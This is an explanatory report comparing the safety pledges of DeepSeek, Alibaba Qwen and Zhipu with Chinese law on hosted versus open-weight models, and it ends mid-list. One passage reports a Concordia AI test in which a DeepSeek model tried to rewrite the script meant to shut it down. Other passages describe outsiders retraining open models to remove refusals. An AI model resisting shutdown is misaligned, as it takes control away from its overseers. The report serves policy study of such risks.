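# DeepSeek, Alibaba Qwen and Zhipu under Chinese and international AI safety commitments

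## The three developers, open weights and the two sets of pledges

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are Chinese companies that develop large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. All three have published open weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, run and alter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable models without publishing the weights. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. In that study, Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later.

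Over the same period, AI developers began signing written safety pledges. Two voluntary pledges are relevant here. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 (the "Seoul commitments") came from an international summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024 (the "Chinese commitments") came from a Chinese industry body. Zhipu signed both, while DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese commitments.

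### The developers

DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, led the chipmaker Nvidia to the largest one-day loss that any company had suffered on the US stock market, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek offers its models through a website and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. It also gives the weights away, mostly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). That licence lets anyone use, change and resell a model with almost no conditions.

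For now, investors' money matters a great deal to DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that company records that surfaced in November 2026 valued it at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). The investors in that round together hold 17.3%, worth roughly 106 billion yuan at that valuation. The internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL put in the most. The state-owned carrier China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the round, which gave it a little over 1% of the company. On these figures, any hold the Chinese state has over DeepSeek comes far more from its regulatory powers than from its shares.

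Alibaba is a publicly traded e-commerce and cloud computing group, and Qwen is both its AI team and the team's family of models. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Free models make commercial sense for Alibaba because developers who build products on Qwen need somewhere to run it, and Alibaba rents out computing power. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said the company expects to gain from that demand. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of the growth to developers who run free Qwen models on its paid infrastructure. They also count more than a billion Qwen downloads and over 200,000 models that others have derived from it.

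Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, is a Beijing company that makes the GLM models. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026 (Yicai Global, *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*, 2026). Revenue in the first half of 2026 reached 954 million yuan ($142 million), nearly five times the figure a year earlier (Osawa, *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half*). Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models in customers' own data centres, but its API and the platform around it brought in 86.5% of revenue in that half, up from 15.2% a year earlier (李, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, 2026). The company still lost 2.07 billion yuan over the six months, and in July it raised about HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares.

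Zhipu's newest large model, GLM-5.3, has its own licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Only organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion must go through a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

In August 2026 GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and work as an autonomous agent. It tied for first place among open models with Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which put it ahead of anything DeepSeek or Alibaba had published by then. ifeng ranked it level with closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Alibaba released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that it scored near the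 top of coding benchmarks, ahead of the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Alibaba kept the model's weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, so nobody outside the company can download it (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

### What changes when a developer publishes weights

With a hosted service, users reach the model through the developer's website, app or API. The model stays on the developer's computers, and users see only its answers. With open weights, users have their own copy of the model. (Open source in the strict sense would also include the training code and data.) The difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights has three consequences that matter for any safety pledge.

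- **Publication cannot be reversed.** A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted service can repair it the same day or switch the service off. Alibaba could delete every Qwen file it has ever put online and still not reach the copies on other people's machines.
- **Guardrails stay behind.** Guardrails are the filters and monitoring that a developer places around a hosted service. A filter may block a request before the model receives it or stop an answer on the way out, and staff can close the account of someone who keeps trying. All of this runs on the developer's servers, and none of it comes with the download, as ifeng's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains.
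- **Others can retrain the model.** Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Those refusals do travel with the weights, because training has written them into the same numbers as everything else the model has learned. But whoever holds the numbers can continue the training, for instance with examples in which the model complies, until the refusals weaken or disappear.

Guardrails affect some behaviours more than others, but the effect can be large. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. People who download the model and run it themselves don't get those guardrails, so they would have to build their own.

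Outsiders routinely retrain open models. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that on 31 October 2026 a company named Interpretic AI published a version of Qwen3.8-27B, one of Alibaba's smaller open models, from which it had removed the political censorship. Many people would welcome that change, but anyone who has the weights can also try to remove a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks, since both the censorship and that refusal are trained behaviour.

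Large models need powerful hardware, which limits who can run them. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum for that model at 217 GB. This is far more than an ordinary laptop can handle, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could easily manage it. A licence can forbid some uses, but it mainly restrains people who have something to lose in court. Open weights also have safety benefits, because outside researchers can examine a published model directly, whereas with a hosted service they depend on the access the developer grants. DeepSeek makes this argument for open weights, and adds that users who run a model themselves keep control of their data.

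Publishing weights mainly affects when a developer must carry out its pledges. A developer that publishes weights has to finish any promised testing before the upload, whereas the developer of a hosted service can release a model, watch how people use it and tighten the guardrails later. One compromise is staged release, in which the developer offers the hosted service first and publishes the weights after further tests, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

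### Who signed what

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Four more companies joined in February 2025, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records no later changes.

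| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | December 2024 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | No | December 2024 |
| Zhipu | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | December 2024 |

The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) translates DeepSeek's Chinese name as "Beijing DeepQuest". It lists MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything". The 17 first signatories also include Tencent and China Mobile, both now investors in DeepSeek.

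The two pledges make similar commitments, sometimes in similar wording, but differ in emphasis. Singer reads the Seoul text as mainly about red lines, the levels of risk a developer says it will not cross, and notes that the Chinese text has a line on safety measures for open-source releases.

They also differ in who backs them. The Chinese commitments were issued by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The ministry also runs the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the research institute that announced them. Promises made through AIIA have become law before. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry pledge, and Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to them.

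### The question

A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, so each company has a reason to hurry unless it expects the others to wait too. Agreements between developers are meant to create that expectation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their pledges in Seoul, while DeepSeek and Alibaba made theirs in a Chinese forum alongside other Chinese companies. If agreements with other developers do not bind DeepSeek and Alibaba, the question is whether the Chinese state does.

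By early 2026, developers had registered 820 language models with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of public AI services, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. A regulator with that reach could in principle make every Chinese developer wait at once, which no voluntary pledge can do. It could not make American developers wait, so even perfect state supervision would solve only the Chinese half of the problem.

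It is less clear whether the state wants to use its powers this way. Stanford HAI finds that government support has contributed substantially to the rise of Chinese open models, and cautions that the support may not last. Kotasthane and colleagues expect the state to begin restricting releases around late 2028, once Chinese models are well established abroad. On that account, the restrictions would serve industrial strategy, and any gain in safety would be a side effect.

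Comparing Zhipu with DeepSeek and Alibaba gives a rough test of whether the Seoul pledge affects behavior. All three work under the same regulators, but Zhipu made an additional promise at Seoul, so if that promise has any effect, Zhipu should disclose more or release models more carefully than the other two. One company is weak evidence, though, and commercial incentives make the comparison harder to interpret. Zhipu now earns most of its income from its hosted service, and customers who download GLM may not pay for it. When Zhipu or Alibaba withholds weights and cites safety, it also has a commercial reason to withhold them.

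### Timeline

- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies, Zhipu among them, make the Seoul commitments.
- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, sign the Chinese commitments.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1.
- 7 February 2025: MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic join the Seoul commitments.
- January 2026: Zhipu's shares begin trading in Hong Kong.
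- 14 August 2026: Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 and holds back its weights.
- 28 August 2026: Zhipu publishes the GLM-5.3 weights after further safety tests.
- 31 October 2026: Interpretic AI publishes a Qwen model with the political censorship removed.
- 16 November 2026: Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max as a hosted service only.
- Late November 2026: Concordia AI reports its shutdown test of a DeepSeek model.
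- 3 December 2026: DeepSeek publishes a policy on when it will withhold weights.
- 4 December 2026: The policy is no longer on DeepSeek's website, ifeng reports, though copies circulate on social media.

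## What the Seoul and Chinese commitments ask of a developer that publishes weights

The main difference between the two pledges is that companies that signed in Seoul promise to withhold a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese commitments, which include no such promise. Signatories to the Chinese commitments do promise to take safety measures when they open-source a model, a subject the Seoul text does not mention.

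### The Seoul commitments

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's public account of which risks it would find intolerable, how it tests for them and what it does when a model comes near them. Zhipu had a little under nine months to publish one, while MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined on 7 February, had three days. Trackers disagree on whether Zhipu did so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) leaves it off a list of twelve companies with published frameworks, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records its framework as published.

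The framework must contain thresholds, the points at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it. In the text the UK government published, each company sets its own thresholds, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them. A threshold can be based on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards around the model or how the company deploys it. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

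The company then works through a sequence:

1. It assesses the risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It checks whether the model has crossed a threshold, or how close it has come.
3. It applies mitigations, such as changing the model's behaviour.
4. It continues developing and deploying only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

If no mitigation can achieve that, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government stressed in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted this rule too.

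In the other clauses, which concern accountability and openness, companies promise to assign staff and resources to carry out the commitments and to report publicly on how they are doing so. They may leave out details that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They also promise to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, which means attacking them as a hostile user would.

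The Seoul text mentions model weights twice, both times referring to unreleased weights that a company should protect from theft, even though some signatories had published theirs. These included Meta, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, whose chief executive used the announcement to restate the institute's commitment to open-sourcing language models.

The general clauses are harder to satisfy for a developer that publishes weights. Companies must consider how well their mitigations work against "foreseeable use and misuse". Suppose Zhipu sets a threshold at substantial help for an amateur trying to break into a company's network, and its testers find that a new model gives this help once someone has trained away its refusals. As a hosted service, the model might stay below the threshold because Zhipu can filter requests and close accounts, but Zhipu can do neither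 for copies that people download and run themselves. The downloadable version could therefore exceed the threshold, in which case Zhipu would have to withhold the weights but could keep the service running. No clause spells this out, but it is hard to see how a company could count a filter as a mitigation for a model it releases without that filter.

Zhipu has some obvious ways to avoid being constrained by the pledge. It chooses its own thresholds, judges its own models against them, and can change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. The pledge also covers only frontier AI, defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this means a developer that always releases models slightly behind the leaders never has to apply its thresholds. That would be odd, since a model six months behind the best can still be dangerous,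 and anyone can download it once its weights are published.

The Seoul text also says companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and should share with those actors the details they can't publish. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Zhipu that is China, so even the international pledge calls for Chinese government input on its thresholds where appropriate.

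### The Chinese commitments

Seventeen companies signed the Chinese commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. There are six:

1. Set up a safety team under a named leader and manage risk from development through deployment. This includes setting "realistic safety risk baselines" and taking "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".
2. Have specialist red-teamers test models before each release or update.
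3. Protect training data against poisoning (deliberate tampering meant to corrupt a model), and encrypt and restrict access to users' data.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that run AI systems, try to break into them regularly, and prepare a response to incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable, what its limits are and what risks it may carry.
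6. Research the safety of new applications, including agents and robots, and share the findings.

The third and fourth commitments mostly concern a company's own servers. They protect people who use Alibaba's hosted Qwen service, but have little effect on copies of Qwen that run on other people's machines. The first, second and fifth matter most for open weights.

The Chinese commitments cover open source in half a sentence of the first commitment. In the Chinese version that CAICT reissued in July 2025, companies take corresponding safety measures *when* they open-source something (开源时). This is slightly more specific about timing than the English, and suggests that the measures can't wait until after the release. But the text gives no examples, so each company decides what is appropriate. A developer could claim to have kept the commitment by removing dangerous material from the training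 data, by publishing the weights only after several months of hosted use, or by adding a paragraph to the licence.

CAICT (中国信息通信研究院) drafted the commitments. Its report *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) warns that open-sourcing makes misuse easier and that simple back-end protections are difficult to apply to open models. This is a fair description of the problem, but it would have been useful to see the measures that CAICT thinks do work.

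A baseline is usually a minimum standard that a company always maintains, whereas a Seoul threshold is a level of danger at which it stops, though the two can overlap. The Chinese phrase translated as "realistic" is closer to "in line with actual needs", which could easily include commercial needs. The report by 中国信息通信研究院 uses Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property as its example of a company's red lines and minimum standards. Its example of a company that grades severe risks and limits deployment accordingly is OpenAI.

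**Testing.** The Chinese commitment is clear about when companies should test, and in one respect it is stronger than Seoul's because it expressly covers updates as well as new releases. It also has no frontier threshold, so it applies to a small Qwen model as much as to a flagship. It is weaker on what companies should test for. For large models, it gives priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The tests that matter most before an irreversible release are those for dangers such as whether the model helps people make pathogens or attack computer networks. The China AI Industry Alliance text mentions neither of these, and it doesn't mention outside testers.

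**Disclosure.** Companies can inform the public through model documentation or service agreements. For open weights, only the documentation is of much use, because someone who downloads a model may never sign a service agreement, whereas documentation can be shared as easily as the weights. An honest description of a model's limits helps everyone who builds on it, but it may also help an attacker choose a model.

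### The two texts side by side

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models generally |
| Thresholds | Each company sets thresholds for intolerable severe risks | "Realistic" baselines, with no mention of intolerable risk |
| Duty to stop | Yes, if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| Testing before release | Risk assessment before deployment; internal and external red-teaming for severe threats | Red-teaming before release or update; priority to reliability and ordinary uses |
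| Publication | A safety framework, plus public reporting on how the company applies it | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and potential risks |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025, for the framework | None in the text |
| Open source | No mention | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Who checks | No named inspector; companies explain what part outsiders play | No named inspector; "oversight of all stakeholders" |
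| On breach | No penalty | No penalty |

The commitments in the table would have different effects on a developer whose new model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If the developer signed in Seoul, it has to compare the result with its threshold and withhold the weights if no safeguard it could add would still work after they are downloaded. If it signed only in China, it has to test the model, describe it and take some measure that it considers appropriate, and can then publish the weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba could release a model that they themselves considered extremely dangerous without breaking any clear term of their pledge, though Chinese law might still stop them.

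### Whether the two pledges converge

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in January 2025, Singer argued that the Chinese and Seoul commitments showed a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. The case is strongest on procedure, since companies in both groups promise red-teaming, safety staff, public information about their models' limits and research on risks. Singer concludes from the shared wording that the Chinese drafters probably modeled their text on the Seoul commitments.

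After the signing, CAICT asked signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI reports that CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as references. This suggests that CAICT was open to American-style frameworks.

But the claim goes too far on severe risk. Singer describes both groups of companies as promising to red-team for severe threats, when only the Seoul companies do. The Chinese commitments include red-teaming, but not for severe threats specifically, and the closest they come is a promise to research "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. Singer acknowledges the difference over red lines and suggests that the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might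 have looked too restrictive. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the gap more important. If the drafters left out the stopping rule because it might slow companies down, they left out the only part of the Seoul commitments that could have delayed a release.

In the January 2026 report, CAICT (中国信息通信研究院) says the Seoul companies promised to complete specified tests before release. Its summary of the commitments leaves out the thresholds and the duty to stop.

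Singer also hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit, much as China had signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in 2023 two weeks after launching its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Only MiniMax and 01.AI joined, and the Future of Life Institute still listed DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories in November 2025. The Seoul and Chinese pledges agree on how a careful company should organise its work but differ on whether it must ever hold back a model.

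### Who stands behind each pledge

Companies did not really negotiate either document among themselves. The British and South Korean governments obtained the Seoul commitments from the companies and announced them. Neither government regulates Zhipu in China, so their influence over it is mostly reputational.

The state has a larger and more direct role in the Chinese pledge. Companies signed the commitments as a form of industry self-regulation, but CAICT (中国信息通信研究院) says in its report that it researched, drafted and issued the text through the AIIA. 汪 (2025) notes in a report on the commitments' relaunch that Yu Xiaohui is both the head of CAICT and the AIIA's secretary-general. CAICT also serves as the alliance's secretariat, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the AIIA a part of CAICT.

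DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu made their promises at least as much to CAICT, an arm of the industry ministry, as to one another. This could make the promises stronger, because a Chinese company that ignores a request from CAICT risks annoying people who write its technical standards. Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the pledge particular weight. But the main AI regulator is the CAC, not the ministry, and the pledge gives CAICT no power to block a release. Concordia AI found CAICT's follow-up serious but noted that the commitments had no binding enforcement. A year later, CAICT was still describing tests of whether companies' disclosures were true as future work.

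Neither pledge gives much assurance to a company that will wait only if its rivals do. Each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds, so Zhipu and OpenAI could stop at quite different points. If both publish their thresholds, each can at least see where the other claims it would stop. The Chinese pledge doesn't require signatories to name such a point, so they can't learn this about each other from it.

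### The July 2025 restatement

On 26 July 2025, CAICT relaunched the Chinese commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association had presented itself in Paris that February as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT. Concordia AI's list of founding members includes no commercial AI developers.

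CnAISDA is a network of these institutions, and its main job is to represent China abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) contrasts it with the British and American institutes, which test models themselves. Some CnAISDA members run their own tests, but the association does not appear to have a testing role. According to AI Frontiers, it had no dedicated staff or budget in 2025. An official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed at the July conference that it had government support, but did not say what kind. CnAISDA could help Chinese experts bring home ideas about severe risk from abroad, but it was not equipped to check a DeepSeek model before release.

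The relaunched document contains seven commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the first five unchanged, including the half-sentence on open source. In the sixth, companies now promise to assess the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" and guard against it, which brings the text somewhat closer to the Seoul commitments. The seventh, which is new, concerns international dialogue and the exchange of good practice. The document doesn't define "high-risk scenarios", drops the earlier references to agents and robots, and still contains no threshold or stopping rule.

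An AI Frontiers article drawing on three researchers' work on CnAISDA described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round of commitments. If DeepSeek had refused to sign a slightly stronger pledge, that would be worrying. A reply called the article highly misleading and argued that the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, so no company had signed it.

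The document reads like a pledge rather than a work plan. It sets out commitments that "we" will treat as a code of conduct, and most of its wording comes directly from the December 2024 text. The closest thing to a work plan is in the accompanying announcement, which 汪 reproduces. There, CAICT says it will work with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing to put the new framework into practice.

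The July text does support the reply on the more important point, though. The members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and research institutes, issue it in their own name. The December 2024 text ended with the names of 17 companies. The July text ends after the seventh commitment and lists no companies, so Alibaba, Zhipu and every other developer are absent from it along with DeepSeek.

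A website that CAICT and the AIIA launched around the same time does list companies. Concordia AI counted 22 there: the original 17 (including DeepSeek), plus Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the same total for the December 2024 commitments. Someone may have privately asked DeepSeek to endorse the new version, and DeepSeek may have declined, but the document gives no reason to think so. It is safer to conclude that all three developers remain signatories to the original six commitments and that none has publicly signed the revised sixth or the new seventh.

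### Later pledges

Companies signed several more pledges in 2026. None of those with published signatories commits DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu to a stopping rule.

The main company pledge at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, covered different subjects from the Seoul commitments. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reported that companies promised to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and other matters, and to evaluate models in more languages and local contexts. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers as participants, but no Chinese company. China had only a limited presence at the summit,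 according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). A DeepSeek signature would have changed little, since neither promise concerns the release of dangerous models.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is closer in subject to the Seoul commitments. Companies promised internal controls, a team to run them, independent outside assessment and oversight by a board committee. They also agreed to watch for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) names the leaders of the American companies Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, but its promise of outside assessment goes further than anything in the Chinese commitments.

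The newer pledges in China mostly cover agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In July 2026, the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents handle personal information, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, CAICT led 20 founding organisations in a broader convention on agents, which covers security, user protection, technical compatibility and faster adoption in industry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) names Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi among the founders, but not DeepSeek or Zhipu. None of the convention's eight measures concerns publishing weights.

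China's international efforts have meanwhile moved towards agreements between states. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Geopolitechs had expected such a body to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy (*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). The new organization's founding members are countries, so if they agreed to limit the release of weights, the limit would reach DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu through the Chinese government.

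## What Chinese law and regulators require before weights are published

Chinese law requires far more of a company that opens a chatbot to the public than of one that only uploads weights. The binding rules on generative AI cover services, so a developer's main duties begin when people in mainland China can use its model, whether or not anyone can download it. Official guidance on AI risk discusses open models, but regulators can't punish a company for ignoring it. The main exception is a draft export control list from October 2026, under which developers would need a licence to publish the weights of their largest models for the first time, though the state would grant it automatically.

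### What the developer of a hosted service must do

The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August that year. Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. The same article exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public.

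Suppose Zhipu wants to open a new GLM chatbot to users in Beijing. It has to do roughly the following:

1. Train the model on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information.
2. Carry out a security assessment. Article 17 requires one for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators read that category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.
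3. File the model. Zhipu sends its assessment to the CAC's local office, along with material such as its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. The local office reviews the file and passes it to the national one.
4. Open the service and keep policing it. If the chatbot produces illegal content, Zhipu must stop it, correct the model (for instance by retraining it) and report the matter to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service.

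A business that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler registration with the local office. If a provider refuses to fix a problem, regulators can order it to suspend the service. A suspension order is a serious threat to a company like Zhipu, which earns most of its revenue from hosted models, but it has no effect on downloaded weights.

The CAC's newer rules also cover services. In April 2026 it introduced measures, effective 15 July, on AI services that imitate human traits for sustained emotional interaction. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen app announced it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its broader agent functions on 15 July. Users also lost access to their earlier conversations with those agents. Removing a popular feature before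 the deadline suggests that Alibaba takes binding CAC rules seriously. But anyone with a downloaded Qwen model could still give it a name and a personality.

### What the assessment tests

The details of the security assessment come from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 it published basic security requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that wants the CAC to accept its filing has strong reason to follow it.

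The 2024 requirements list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields.

Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Developers also run refusal tests, in which the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

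These tests measure how a model answers ordinary questions, not what it could do for somebody who has retrained it. In the same document, TC260 tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the possibility that models could be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But none of those dangers is named among the 31 risks or has its own pass mark. A model could pass the assessment comfortably and still give a skilled attacker a lot of help once someone had removed its refusals.

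### Whether uploading weights counts as a service

If Zhipu uploads the weights to Hugging Face, the American website where developers share models, and doesn't open a chatbot, it has nothing to file on a plain reading of the Measures. The Measures cover services that generate content for the public, and a file of weights generates nothing until somebody runs it. Article 22 also counts companies that offer generation through an API as providers, but an API is still a service running on the provider's computers. Article 2 concerns only the public inside mainland China, and most people who download from Hugging Face are outside it.

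The answer is a little less certain for ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site in China. Its audience includes the mainland public, and Article 22 covers APIs "and other means" (等方式). A regulator could argue that offering a model for download is one of those other means. This argument seems weak, because the article requires a generation service, and users who download a model do the generating themselves. But if the site also offers an online demo, the demo is a service and falls under the Measures.

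The duties in the Measures fall on whoever uses the weights to offer a service to the public. A Chinese start-up that downloads Qwen and builds a public chatbot becomes the provider and must meet those duties itself. A hospital that runs the same model only for its own staff has no such duties, and neither does a user in Brazil.

Developers still have two reasons to file models whose weights they publish. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all run chatbots in China, so they usually have to file a version of the model anyway. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, companies that built services on someone else's foundation model also had to choose one that regulators had already accepted. An unfiled open model would therefore have been unattractive to Chinese businesses, which Alibaba in particular wants as cloud customers.

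Neither of these requires a developer to file before publishing weights. DeepSeek could publish weights today and file its chatbot next month without breaking the Measures. The filing should come first, because nobody can undo the release of weights.

### Ethics committees and the Cybersecurity Law

The state's ethics rules apply at the research stage, before the filing rules do. In 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures on science and technology ethics review, effective 1 December that year. An organisation working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members and can approve a project, ask for changes or reject it. The organisation registers the committee on a national platform and reports on its work each year.

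Some projects need a second review by outside experts, including those developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. In August 2025 the industry ministry published a draft AI-specific version of the rules for comment. The draft kept internal committees and outside review for sensitive projects.

Ethics review covers research, so it could in principle stop a dangerous model before anyone decides how to release it. It is the closest thing in binding Chinese law to a check on open weights before October 2026. But the first reviewers belong to the organisation whose project they are reviewing (DeepSeek has such a committee). The 2023 measures also set no level of dangerous capability at which a committee must reject a project, so one company's committee could reject the release of a model that another's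 would approve.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI in which the state promises to support research, data and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI judged the revision to be mainly a policy signal, with no new binding obligations for developers and nothing that directly addresses the use of AI in cyberattacks.

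### The status of a Chinese AI law

China has no general AI law. *AI Safety in China* describes the government's strategy as adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. Several drafts of a general law exist, but scholars wrote them. The best known, the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, came out of a research project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Cheung and Wang stress in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that neither the legislature nor the State Council, China's cabinet, asked for it. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported on further expert drafts.

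The scholars' proposals are still worth knowing because some of them would change the position on weights completely. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- For basic and general-purpose open-source technology, developers would only make a regulatory filing.
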